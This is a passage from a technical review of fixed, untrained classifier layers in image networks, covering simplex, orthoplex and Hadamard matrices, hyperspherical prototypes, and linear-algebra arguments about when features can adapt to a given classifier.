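The Hadamard row is the most direct test of freezing, because nothing trainable sits between the original features and the fixed matrix. Across the five networks, the Hadamard classifier differed from the learned one by −0.04, −0.06, +0.30, +0.10 and −0.83 points. On CIFAR, it also stayed close to the learned classifier at full width, except in the VGG networks, where it was as much as 5.4 points worse.

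### What the junction layer gives back

Pernici and colleagues list the savings for ResNet-50 as 7.94% of all parameters with the cube, 4.01% with the orthoplex and 0.01% with the simplex. The simplex saves so little because the trainable 2048 × 999 junction layer in front of it is almost as large as the matrix it replaces.

Together, the junction layer and the simplex can reproduce any learned classifier, and a short formula shows how. Let S be the matrix whose K columns are the simplex vectors. Multiplying a list of K logits z by S^T S subtracts their average and multiplies the result by K/(K−1), because S^T S has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(K−1) everywhere else. Now take any learned classifier, with logits z = W^T x + b, and let the junction layer output

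u = ((K−1)/K) · S (W^T x + b)

The vector u is a linear function of x, so a junction layer with a bias can compute it. The fixed simplex then turns u into S^T u, which is z minus the average of its entries. Subtracting the same number from every entry does not change the softmax output, so the probabilities are exactly those of the learned classifier.

A textbook example has logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 for cat, chicken and dog. With the class vectors (0.97, −0.26), (−0.26, 0.97) and (−0.71, −0.71), the formula gives u = (0.12, 1.10). The fixed classifier maps u to −0.17, 1.03 and −0.87, which are the original logits minus their average of 1.17.

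A model with a junction layer and a fixed simplex can express the same functions as one with a learned classifier, and it also trains almost identically. The product V of the junction layer and the simplex S acts as the classifier on x. A gradient step changes the junction layer by an amount proportional to S(p − y)x^T, where p − y is the vector of differences between predicted and correct probabilities. The change in V^T is then proportional to S^T S(p − y)x^T. Since the entries of p − y sum to zero, this equals K/(K−1) times (p − y)x^T, the step a learned classifier would take, where K is the number of classes. For a thousand classes the factor is 1.001. Momentum and weight decay carry over in the same way, and the feature extractor receives the same gradient.

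With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a fixed simplex behind a junction layer of this width is equivalent to a learned classifier with 0.1% larger gradients, except that the starting values may differ. SE-ResNeXt-50 used this optimizer, so its 0.30-point gain over the original network mostly reflects chance and the effect of starting values. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 used Adam and RMSProp, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so the equivalence is not exact for them. The simplex results on ImageNet provide almost no evidence about whether a network needs a trained last layer, because these networks had one.

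*Fix Your Features* and its successor also describe the position of the features as known in advance. When a junction layer is used, this is true of its 999-dimensional output, but the feature extractor's 2048-dimensional output can still rotate freely, and the junction layer will adapt to the rotation.

This objection applies less to the orthoplex results. Even with the junction layer, each class vector is exactly opposite that of one other class, so the network trains 500 directions instead of a learned classifier's 1000. The orthoplex network's accuracy was 0.40 points below the original ResNet-50 and 0.50 below the original EfficientNet-B2, which suggests that about half of the last layer's weights are nearly dispensable. The cube keeps only 20,480 trainable weights between the 2048 features and the logits, and its loss of accuracy is large.

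A junction layer would keep the angles between class vectors fixed if it could only rotate its input, but Pernici and colleagues do not restrict their junction layer in this way. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* applies this restriction to whole networks. Each neuron's weights are a fixed random vector multiplied by a trainable orthogonal matrix, which all neurons in the layer share.

### Training speed

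Pernici and colleagues claim that a network with a fixed classifier needs fewer epochs to train. It also needs slightly less computation per epoch, but they consider this saving negligible. On SE-ResNeXt-50, the learned classifiers took about 150 epochs to reach the accuracy that the simplex reached in 50 and the orthoplex in 90, though this lead shrank toward the end of training. On DenseNet-169, the simplex and orthoplex were at least as fast as the learned classifier, and the cube was the slowest.

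The comparison with the simplex has the same problem as the accuracy figures. On DenseNet-169 the learned classifier in the plot is the one with 999 features, which also has a junction layer, and the same is probably true for SE-ResNeXt-50. If so, the simplex network in effect has one ordinary trained last layer, while the network with the learned classifier has two trained layers in a row, and the difference shows how much the superfluous layer slows training. The learning rate for SE-ResNeXt-50 also dropped tenfold at three points. Accuracy usually jumps after such a drop, so a small difference just before one can greatly change the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy.

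### When there are fewer features than classes

Hoffer and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with 512 and 256 features, fewer than the thousand classes, and lost no accuracy by fixing the classifier. Pernici and colleagues found that their Hadamard classifier fails when there are fewer features than classes. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with 50 features reached 78.22% with a learned classifier and 50.33% with a Hadamard one. Pernici and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of mutually perpendicular vectors, which forces some classes into a common subspace, and add that the effect is weaker with more classes. The lack of perpendicular vectors can't be the whole explanation, because the corners of a cube aren't mutually perpendicular either, and they work far better in even fewer dimensions.

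The failure comes from how the matrix is built. Sylvester's standard method doubles a matrix by arranging four copies of it in a square and flipping the signs of the bottom-right copy, so the bottom-left copy is identical to the top-left one. For ten classes, this gives a matrix of 16 rows and columns in which the left half of rows 9 to 16 repeats the left half of rows 1 to 8. A classifier with five features keeps only the first five columns, so class 9 gets the same vector as class 1, and class 10 the same as class 2. The network can't tell the classes in each pair apart, whatever its features are, and a bias doesn't help because it favours the same class in each pair for every input.

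Qian and colleagues note that for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, rows 513 to 1000 are copies of rows 1 to 488. In general, the number of different rows in the first d columns is the smallest power of two that is at least d, or the number of classes K if that is smaller. With five features and ten classes there are 8 different rows, and with 50 features and a hundred classes there are 64.

None of these papers predicts the Hadamard classifier's accuracy. When several classes share a vector, the network can predict only one of them. If it can predict only 64 of 100 equally common classes, its accuracy cannot exceed 64%. Multiplying this ceiling by the accuracy of the learned classifier with the same number of features gives an estimate for the Hadamard classifier. The CIFAR figures below are for ResNet-50, and those for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, are for a smaller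 network.

| Dataset | Classes | d | Different rows | Learned accuracy | Predicted for Hadamard | Reported for Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 93.15 | 18.6 | 19.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 95.03 | 38.0 | 37.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 95.18 | 76.1 | 75.99 |
| EMNIST | 47 | 6 | 8 | 86.96 | 14.8 | 15.12 |
| EMNIST | 47 | 24 | 32 | 87.66 | 59.7 | 60.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7 | 8 | 74.96 | 6.0 | 5.91 |
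| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 64 | 78.22 | 50.1 | 50.33 |

The predictions are within 0.7 points of the reported figures in every row but the first. With two different vectors, the network only has to sort the pictures into two groups, which is easier than naming the class, so its accuracy comes close to the 20% ceiling. The failure disappears once all the classifier's rows are different. With nine features on CIFAR-10, the Hadamard classifier reached 95.53% accuracy, against 95.08% for the learned one.

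The same calculation shows that Hoffer and colleagues cannot have used this matrix in their tests with few features, because it would have capped ImageNet accuracy at 51.2% with 512 features and 25.6% with 256, far too low to match a learned classifier. They most likely used a random matrix, in which no two class vectors coincide. A thousand random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and even the closest two are about 78 degrees apart. In principle, the closest two could be farther apart. The Welch bound, a lower limit that Gao and colleagues give for the largest cosine between K unit vectors in d dimensions, is √((K−d)/(d(K−1))). For K = 1000 and d = 512 it is only 0.031, which corresponds to 88.2 degrees.

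Keeping the Hadamard matrix at full length also avoids the repeats, because any two rows then differ in exactly half of their entries. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) uses full-length rows as class codes.

Another way is to pick better columns. In the Sylvester matrix with 16 rows, the second, third, fifth and ninth columns contain every possible combination of four signs, one per row. Restricted to these columns, the rows are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, so the cube classifier is a truncated Hadamard matrix. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 94.86% accuracy with these columns and 37.89% with the first four.

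The fixed orthonormal classifier of Qian and colleagues has no duplicate vectors, but it still lost 3.3 points on ImageNet with 512 features. The orthoplex lost only 0.4 points with 500 features, but it had a trained junction layer in front of it.

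## Class vectors placed on a sphere before training

Hoffer and colleagues and Pernici and colleagues started from an ordinary last layer and stopped training it. Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019), in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, started from prototype networks, in which each class vector is the average output for that class's training examples, and a new picture is assigned to the class with the nearest average. They point out that training such a network is circular, because training moves the outputs toward their class averages, but every update changes all the outputs and so moves the averages too. Recomputing the exact averages would take a pass through the whole training set after each update, so earlier methods used rough estimates or kept to tasks with few examples. Mettes and colleagues instead place the class vectors on a sphere of radius 1 before training and never move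 them.

### Spreading the vectors

In two dimensions, the best arrangement divides the circle into equal slices. In three or more, Mettes and colleagues face the Tammes problem and search numerically for K unit vectors whose largest pairwise cosine is as small as possible. Reducing the largest cosine directly would move only one pair of vectors per step, so they take each vector's cosine with its nearest neighbour and minimize the average:

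(1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} p_i · p_j

After every step of gradient descent, the vectors are rescaled to length 1. Minimizing the average can leave a few pairs too close. For 100 vectors in 100 dimensions, the closest pair was 87 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.05), whereas every pair in a simplex would be 90.6 degrees apart.

The loss for a training picture is (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle between the network's output and the vector of the correct class. (The printed formula takes the absolute value of the dot product, which would also give a low loss to outputs that point the opposite way, but the printed gradient has no absolute value.) This loss pulls the output toward the correct class vector but does not push it away from the others. It would be useless with learned class vectors, because training could make them all identical and send every picture to the same point. Fixing the vectors far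 apart prevents this. The pull also weakens quickly near the correct vector. For outputs of equal length, it is about 380 times weaker at 10 degrees than at 90.

### Accuracy and the number of dimensions

Mettes and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with outputs of different sizes. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column is for vectors placed partly according to word meanings.

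| Dimensions | Spread vectors | Spread vectors with word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| 10 | 51.1 | 57.0 |
| 25 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| 50 | 64.7 | – |
| 100 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| 200 | 63.7 | 64.7 |

A learned classifier with softmax reached 64.4%, and the fixed vectors matched it at 50 and 100 dimensions. Both figures are low for this network, since Qian and colleagues got 69.46% from a ResNet-32 with a learned classifier. The training recipe may therefore have suited softmax badly. The fixed vectors had a clearer lead when examples were scarce, reaching 47.3% against 43.1% for softmax on a set of 200 bird species with about 30 training pictures each. The two networks used different losses as well as different class vectors, so either could explain the lead.

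Mettes and colleagues write that they maintain accuracy when they remove three quarters of the dimensions. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for ResNet-32 and from 73.4% to 69.1% for the larger DenseNet-121.

Mettes and colleagues also trained with one-hot vectors, which are all at right angles to each other. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the ResNet-32 reached 33.1% with one-hot vectors and 44.7% with spread vectors, a gain they attribute to the angles beyond 90 degrees. But 200 vectors can't all be more than 90.3 degrees apart, and a third of a degree is unlikely to explain 11.6 points. The loss is a more likely cause. One-hot vectors all have a positive component along their average, so if the loss doesn't push outputs away from the wrong classes' vectors, the network can lower it on every picture by producing that average. Spread vectors average out to roughly zero,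 which removes this shortcut. With DenseNet-121 the gap was only 2.2 points. Under softmax, where orthonormal and simplex classifiers are practically equivalent, the difference should disappear.

A trained linear layer precedes the fixed vectors here, because the same ResNet-32 has to produce anything from 3 to 200 outputs and only a trainable last layer of the chosen width can do that. This is a junction layer, so the tie at 100 dimensions is only weak evidence about whether a network needs a trained linear layer. The result at 25 dimensions, 1.4 points below softmax, is more informative because a layer that narrow can't reproduce most learned classifiers.

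### Placing related classes near each other

Spreading the class vectors apart treats all classes alike, but a network with few output dimensions has to put some of them close together. Mettes and colleagues choose these classes using word2vec, which gives each word a vector based on the words that surround it in text. Using the word vectors of the class names directly as class vectors worked badly, with 57.6% accuracy in 100 dimensions, because some names have similar vectors. The closest pair was only about 42 degrees apart.

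They therefore use only the order of the similarities. For every three classes i, j and k, the word vectors determine whether i is closer to j or to k. A second loss, added to the spreading loss, penalizes class vectors that reverse this order. Adding this loss raised accuracy by 5.9 points in 10 dimensions and by 1.0 in 25, but lowered it by 1.2 in 100 dimensions.

The gain could come from the altered angles or from similar classes having neighbouring vectors. To separate the two, Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, retrained the network on CIFAR-100 using the ten-dimensional vectors with word meanings published by Mettes and colleagues. They compared the original assignment of classes with random reassignments of the same vectors, which keep every angle and change only which class gets which vector. The original assignment scored about 7 points higher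 than the random ones. The random assignments that Pernici and colleagues tested could not have revealed this gain.

Tao and colleagues found that the assignment of vectors to classes mattered much less when there were more dimensions than classes. Their system recognizes objects in photographs, and each object's fixed class vector consists of measurements of its scanned 3D shape. The vectors have 45 dimensions, for 28 or 18 objects. A small trained network connects frozen image features to these vectors. On household objects, giving each object its own shape vector beat shuffled assignments by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 4.7). On two sets of industrial parts, the differences were 0.8 and 2.0 points, and both intervals included zero.

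Names are also a poor guide to how things look. Haney and Lavin (2020), in *Fine-Grain Few-Shot Vision via Domain Knowledge as Hyperspherical Priors*, note that "Florida jay" and "cardinal" are similar as bird names, but one bird is blue and the other red. They replaced word vectors with visible attributes such as wing colour and bill shape. They used a decision tree to select the most informative of 312 attributes, then averaged these over each species' pictures to get a vector for that species. This vector can serve as the class vector or determine which of a set of evenly spread vectors the species gets.

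Haney and Lavin tested the features on 30 species left out of training. The network had to tell five of them apart after seeing one example of each, using those examples as new class vectors. Accuracy was 59.48% when the training vectors were based on attributes and 53.33% when they were only spread apart. With five examples per species, the gap shrank to 0.92 percentage points. Placing the vectors by meaning therefore improved the features, at least when the new classes resembled the old ones. Later experiments with fixed classifiers show that keeping related classes as far apart as unrelated ones can do harm.

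### A simplex from a recursive formula

The numerical search is unnecessary if the network can have K − 1 output dimensions, because the simplex is then the exact answer. Kasarla and colleagues build it one class at a time. For two classes the vectors are 1 and −1 on a line. To go from k classes to k + 1, they

- add a new first coordinate and place the new class at (1, 0, …, 0);
- give every old vector −1/k as its first coordinate;
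- multiply the old coordinates by √(1 − 1/k²), so that the old vectors keep length 1.

For three classes this gives the familiar equilateral triangle, and the next step gives the four corners of a tetrahedron:

- (1, 0, 0)
- (−1/3, 0.943, 0)
- (−1/3, −0.471, 0.816)
- (−1/3, −0.471, −0.816)

The new vector has a cosine of −1/k with every old one, given by the first coordinate. Any two old vectors had a cosine of −1/(k−1). Their new cosine is 1/k² − (1 − 1/k²)/(k−1), which also equals −1/k.

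The formula works only for K − 1 dimensions. For fewer dimensions, Lindström, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry*, use error-correcting codes, which are sets of bit strings that differ from each other in many places. Turning each bit into +1/√n or −1/√n gives a unit vector in n dimensions, and two strings that differ in h places have a cosine of 1 − 2h/n. With a Reed–Muller code, 100 classes fit into 64 dimensions with no angle below 90 degrees. Any two strings in this code differ in half their places or in all of them, so the vectors are corners of an orthoplex in a different orientation. The orthoplex of Pernici and colleagues needs only 50 dimensions for the same classes. The codes are more useful in fewer than 50 dimensions, where they provide arrangements between the orthoplex and the crowded cube.

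### Results with the recursive matrix

Kasarla and colleagues placed their matrix after a trained linear layer with K − 1 outputs and used softmax with cross-entropy. They tested it on balanced data and on long-tailed versions, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. An imbalance of 0.01 means the rarest class has a hundredth as many images as the most common one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

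| Network and data | Without the matrix | With the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 75.77 | 76.54 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100, imbalance 0.01 | 35.02 | 38.85 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 94.63 | 95.09 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, imbalance 0.01 | 56.98 | 69.70 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, long-tailed ImageNet | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 77.9 | 78.5 |

The gains held up when they repeated the CIFAR runs five times. They also tested whether a network trained on CIFAR-100 can detect pictures that belong to none of its classes. They scored each picture using all its logits and measured how often a familiar picture scored higher than an unfamiliar one. The matrix raised this figure from 73.9% to 85.4% when the unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, but only from 75.2% to 76.0% when they were scenes such as streets and rooms.

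These gains are hard to explain by better separation. Under stochastic gradient descent, which Kasarla and colleagues used, a trained layer followed by a fixed simplex learns almost exactly like an ordinary learned classifier. For ten classes, the only lasting difference is that the combined classifier's gradients are 11% larger. For ResNet-32, they also multiplied the fixed matrix by 0.1, which slows the combined classifier's learning about a hundredfold. But they write that this was only slightly better than no scaling, so most of the 12.7-point gain on long-tailed CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

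The most likely cause is some other difference between the two set-ups, possibly weak baselines. The ResNet-50 without the matrix was 2.1 points below the 75.3% that Hoffer and colleagues cite for a learned classifier, and the matrix did not close that gap. On CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, Koromilas and colleagues later reached 70.2% with an ordinary learned classifier, more than Kasarla and colleagues got with the matrix. A fixed simplex reached 71.3% in that comparison, but on CIFAR-100 it was 1.2 points worse than the learned classifier.

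Kasarla and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they let training update the matrix, and concluded that separation should stay fixed. With a trainable matrix, though, the network has two trained linear layers in a row. The comparison suggests that the extra layer does harm, but it does not test whether one trained layer is better than none.

### Fixed output layers in binary networks

In a binary network all weights and activations are +1 or −1, so a chip can run it with very little computation. Ordinary gradients don't work on such values, so *BEP* (Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues, 2025) trains these networks by passing back the desired activations of each layer, also as +1s and −1s. The output layer is a fixed matrix with one row of +1s and −1s per class. The desired activations of the last trained layer are the row of the correct class, since no other pattern gives that class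 a higher logit. Because the row is fixed, the layers below have a target that does not move during training, which is the advantage Mettes and colleagues wanted.

Colombo and colleagues choose the rows by starting from random ones and flipping single entries whenever this lowers an objective. The objective is the sum of the dot products between all pairs of rows, plus a multiple of their variance. The variance term is needed because the sum alone is lowest whenever every column has as many +1s as −1s, which ten classes could achieve with five identical rows and five copies of the opposite row. If the sum is at this minimum and all dot products are equal, the cosine between any two rows is −1/(K−1), as in a simplex.

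Colombo and colleagues report that a fixed, well-separated output layer consistently gave the best results in their experiments, and that keeping it fixed worked better than training it. They publish no figures for either comparison. Their headline gain of up to 6.89 points is over an earlier way of training binary networks and does not measure the effect of the output layer. This design also has a trained matrix before the fixed one, but the trained matrix has binary entries and is followed by a sign function.

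### Learned class vectors and class averages in 2026

Koromilas and colleagues keep the idea of class prototypes on a sphere but learn their positions during training instead of fixing them in advance. Their two new losses, NTCE and NONL, use features and class vectors that are both rescaled to length 1.

The losses reverse the usual comparison. Ordinary softmax compares one picture with all K class vectors. NTCE compares one class vector with all the pictures in the current batch, the group of pictures that the network processes in one training step. With u_i for the rescaled feature vector of picture i, w for the class vector of its true class and τ for a preset number that plays the part of 1/scale, the loss is

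−log [ exp(w · u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(w · u_j / τ) ]

where j runs over the batch. A batch of 4,096 pictures offers far more comparisons than a thousand classes do. But other pictures of the same class also appear in the sum, so the loss pushes them away from their own class vector. NONL leaves them out.

On ImageNet, NTCE reached 76.7% accuracy and NONL 76.5% in single runs, at most 0.3 points more than softmax with rescaled features and class vectors. The new losses also depend on large batches. With 2,048 images per batch, NONL fell to 75.0%, below the 75.4% of an ordinary learned classifier. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where NONL averaged 73.38% over five runs, against 72.32% for rescaled softmax and 72.16% for the ordinary classifier.

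The variant that Koromilas and colleagues call fixed prototypes uses supervised contrastive learning, which trains the network without class vectors. It pulls the outputs for pictures of the same class together and pushes the others apart. The outputs come from a projection head, a small trained network that reduces 2,048 features to 128 in their ImageNet experiments. Researchers usually then discard this head, freeze the feature extractor and train a linear classifier on its features. Koromilas and colleagues instead keep the head and use the average output of each class as its class vector, which takes a single pass through the training set.

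| Classifier after contrastive training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained linear classifier | 95.0 | 73.9 | 84.8 | 75.1 |
| Class averages | 95.0 | 73.9 | 86.8 | 75.1 |

The averages match the trained classifier's accuracy on three datasets and beat it by two points on the fourth. On ImageNet, using them saves about three hours on eight graphics processors, after about 25 hours of contrastive training. The projection head is necessary for the averages to match the classifier. When Koromilas and colleagues trained without it, the averages reached 70.1% on ImageNet and the linear classifier 71.0%.

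They also prove that, on balanced data, the contrastive loss has the same minimizers as a softmax-like loss that uses the class averages as class vectors, and they take this to justify using the averages throughout training. The accuracies are the stronger argument, because these networks do not reach the minimum, and two losses with the same minimizers can differ everywhere else.

These vectors are computed from the data, like the averages in older prototype networks, so they are not a fixed classifier despite the name. Koromilas and colleagues compute them only after the features have stopped changing, which avoids the circularity that Mettes and colleagues described.

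## Why a feature extractor can adapt to a given classifier

Koromilas and colleagues fit the class vectors to finished features, whereas with a fixed classifier the features have to fit class vectors that already exist. Hoffer and colleagues think this works because the earlier layers can learn features that are easy to separate even for a classifier that is never trained. A short linear algebra argument supports this explanation for networks with at least as many features as classes.

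### Moving the classifier into the feature extractor

Take any trained network with feature vector x and learned classifier W, and let Q be an orthonormal classifier of the same size, so that Q^T Q is the identity matrix. Now suppose that the feature extractor outputs

x' = Q W^T x

instead of x. The fixed classifier Q then produces the logits

Q^T x' = Q^T Q W^T x = W^T x

which are the logits of the original network. This holds for every input, so the two networks agree on every probability and every prediction. The learned biases can stay as they are.

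The formula works because W^T x is the vector of K logits. Multiplying by Q places them in the feature vector along perpendicular directions, one per logit, and multiplying by Q^T recovers them. The new feature extractor therefore includes the old classifier's multiplication by W^T.

Two classes and two features are enough for an example. Let W have the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let x = (1, 2). The logits are 2 and 3. For Q, take the 2 × 2 Hadamard matrix divided by √2, whose columns are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Then

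x' = 2 · (0.71, 0.71) + 3 · (0.71, −0.71) = (3.54, −0.71)

and the dot products of x' with the columns of Q are again 2 and 3.

The predictions stay the same, but the geometry of the features changes. A second picture with x = (2, 1) has logits of 4 and 3. The angle between the two pictures' feature vectors is 37 degrees in the original network and only 19 degrees in the new one. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, proves more generally that logits do not determine the lengths of the feature vectors or the angles between them. Two networks that classify identically can therefore differ in how useful their features are for other tasks.

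### What the argument requires

K perpendicular columns need at least K dimensions, but the columns don't have to be perpendicular. If the columns of a fixed matrix F are linearly independent, x' = F (F^T F)^(−1) W^T x also reproduces the logits. Softmax requires even less, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. According to Beggas, the exact condition for a classifier without biases is that its columns span K − 1 dimensions after their average is subtracted from each. A simplex meets this condition with d = K − 1.

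With fewer dimensions, a fixed classifier cannot produce some sets of probabilities. Take four classes in two dimensions, with class vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The logits always have the form (a, −a, b, −b), so when class 1 has the largest logit, class 2 can never have the second largest. A learned classifier could make class 2 second by placing the two class vectors next to each other. But accuracy depends only on which class has the largest logit, and any class can have it if the feature vector points along its class vector. The exact argument therefore fails with too few dimensions, though accuracy does not necessarily drop.

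**A layer that can apply the map.** Some part of the network has to multiply by the d by d matrix Q W^T. If the feature extractor ends in a linear layer, that layer's weights can be multiplied by Q W^T without changing their size. The junction layer in front of a regular polytope classifier is such a layer. ResNet-50 has no such layer, because its last block adds a correction to its input and applies a ReLU, and the network then averages the result over the picture. The matrix can be applied before or after the averaging with the same result, but a matrix that mixes features generally gives a different result before a ReLU than after it. The earlier layers therefore have to change instead, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that they can.

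The argument is therefore exact only for networks that keep a trainable linear layer, and fixing the classifier saves the least in those networks. For ResNet-50, the algebra is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result of Hoffer and colleagues, in which fixed and trained classifiers were equally accurate.

**Negative features.** A feature extractor that ends in a ReLU can't output (3.54, −0.71) because the second entry is negative. Adding (0, 0.71) to every feature vector turns this one into (3.54, 0), but it also changes the logits from 2 and 3 to 2.5 and 2.5, so the classes tie. A bias of (−0.5, 0.5) restores the original logits. In general, adding a vector a to all features requires a bias of −Q^T a. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* describes this correction for the simplex. The shift has to be the same for all inputs and large enough to make the most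 negative entry nonnegative. Such a shift always exists for a finite training set.

Networks with learned classifiers make the same correction during training. In this paper's ResNet-18 networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the biases came to cancel the logits of the average feature vector.

Hoffer and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length 1. In the example, x = (1, 2) has logits of 2 and 3 and x = (2, 4) has logits of 4 and 6, so the probability of the second class is 73% for one picture and 88% for the other. The two versions of x' differ only in length, so they are identical after rescaling, and the network gives both pictures the same probabilities.

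The formula for x' therefore fails, but the network can still express the difference by changing the direction of the feature vector. With a scale of 3.61, it can produce logits of 1.34 and 3.34 for the second picture, which have the same gap as 4 and 6, while the scaled feature vector keeps the same length as the first picture's. The scale does limit how confident the network can be about any picture. At 3.61, no picture can get more than 99.4% for either class.

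This makes Hoffer and colleagues' conjecture about their higher training error on CIFAR-10 more specific. With normalization, a network can still be less confident on some pictures than on others, but it cannot raise its confidence on selected pictures above the common limit.

### Orthonormal and simplex classifiers under softmax

Let q_1, …, q_K be the columns of an orthonormal classifier and m their average. The vectors

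s_k = c (q_k − m), with c = √(K/(K−1))

form a simplex of unit vectors. If the orthonormal classifier gives x the logits z_k, with average z̄, the simplex gives it the logits c (z_k − z̄). In the softmax, the factor exp(−c z̄) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

exp(c (z_k − z̄)) / Σ_j exp(c (z_j − z̄)) = exp(c z_k) / Σ_j exp(c z_j)

The simplex therefore gives the same probabilities as the orthonormal classifier with its logits multiplied by c. With ten classes, a simplex with scale 9.49 is equivalent to an orthonormal classifier with scale 10.

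In the two-class example, the simplex vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). For x' = (3.54, −0.71), they give logits of −0.71 and 0.71. Dividing by c = 1.41 gives −0.5 and 0.5, which are the original logits, 2 and 3, minus their average. The first entry of x' doesn't affect the logits because both simplex vectors have 0 as their first entry.

Training is also equivalent if the scales are constant and matched as above. In the gradient for the feature vector, each class vector is multiplied by p_k − y_k. These factors sum to zero, so the average m cancels, and the feature extractor receives the same gradient from both classifiers at every step. Two feature extractors that start from the same weights therefore stay identical, apart from rounding. If training also adjusts the scale, the simplex's effective scale changes faster by a factor of K/(K−1).

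A large difference in accuracy between the two under softmax must therefore come from something else, such as a different rotation, scale or random start.

### Losses that depend on the average logit

The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant to all the logits does not change the softmax output. It does change the squared loss, Σ_k (z_k − y_k)². The targets for this loss are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so they sum to 1, while the logits of a simplex classifier without biases always sum to 0. For three classes, the closest such logits to (1, 0, 0) are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with a loss of 1/3. For K classes, the loss is at least 1/K for any features. An orthonormal classifier can match the targets exactly, and so can a simplex classifier if every class has a bias of 1/K.

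The same difference appears when the classifier is learned. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) studies a simplified model of training in which every feature vector is a free variable. It proves that with squared loss and weak enough weight decay, the best class vectors are perpendicular if there is no bias and form a simplex if the bias is free. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) also finds that the simplex depends on the bias. The equivalence also fails for the loss that Mettes and colleagues used, which depends only on the angle to the correct class vector.

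Changing the loss doesn't always change the predictions. Sezer (2026), in *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry*, fits a linear layer to frozen features by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The layer outputs a vector for each picture, and the predicted class is the one whose class vector has the largest dot product with that output. Sezer proves that replacing one-hot class vectors with a simplex never changes the predicted class, because it multiplies every class's score by the same positive number and then shifts every score by the same amount. The predictions also matched on features from a vision transformer and a ResNet-50.

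The result doesn't apply if the class vectors have fewer than K − 1 dimensions or if a later step changes the fitted weights in a non-linear way. It also doesn't cover systems that use the size of a score, for instance to reject pictures that belong to none of the classes.

### Random vectors in many dimensions

Hardt and Ma used a random matrix as their last layer. Its columns are nearly perpendicular without any special construction. If we rotate the space so that one of two random vectors of length 1 becomes (1, 0, …, 0), their dot product is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and the entries all have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The dot product is therefore typically about 1/√d in size.

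With many classes, some pairs will be closer than is typical. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives how the smallest angle among many random vectors behaves. Its formula gives the last column of this table.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Typical deviation from 90° | Closest pair among 1000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 3.6° | 73° |
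| 512 | 0.044 | 2.5° | 78° |
| 2048 | 0.022 | 1.3° | 84° |

Cai and colleagues also prove that all the angles approach 90 degrees as long as the logarithm of the number of vectors stays small compared with the number of dimensions. The number of classes can therefore grow much faster than the number of features while random class vectors stay nearly perpendicular.

Class vectors can be nearly perpendicular in pairs without being linearly independent. Among a thousand random vectors in 512 dimensions, 488 are linear combinations of the other 512, so no linear map of the features can make a fixed classifier reproduce every learned one. Classification can still work, because if all vectors have length 1, a feature vector that points along its class vector has a logit of 1 for that class and at most about 0.2 for any other.

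### Hardt and Ma's theorem

Hardt and Ma prove that a residual network can map every training example exactly onto a random vector assigned to its class, even if the labels are arbitrary. They assume that all inputs have length 1 and that no two are closer than some fixed distance. For n examples and K classes, a network with on the order of n log n + K² weights is enough.

The proof builds the network explicitly:

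1. A random matrix maps each input to k numbers, where k is proportional to log n. This roughly preserves the distances between the examples.
2. Each class gets a random unit vector in the same k dimensions.
3. Each residual block moves k examples onto their class vectors and leaves the rest where they are. After n/k blocks, all the examples have moved.
4. A final layer compares the result with the random class vectors and outputs the label.

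A block computes h + V ReLU(Uh + s), and each of its k hidden units handles one example. The row of U for that unit is the example's vector, and the bias s subtracts a threshold, so the unit is positive for that example and zero for all the others. The matching column of V then moves the example to its class vector by adding the difference between the two. Examples that earlier blocks have moved don't activate the units in later blocks, because random class vectors are unlikely to be close to any remaining example.

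With k = 100, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need 500 blocks of 20,000 weights each, or 10 million weights. The network that Hardt and Ma trained had more weights, 13.5 million, but only 27 blocks. Since k depends on the number of examples and not on the number of classes, the theorem also covers networks with fewer features than classes.

### Existence, training and generalization

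The network in this proof is a lookup table with one hidden unit per training image. It classifies every training image correctly. Most other images aren't close to any training image, so they activate none of these units, and the final layer outputs zero for every class.

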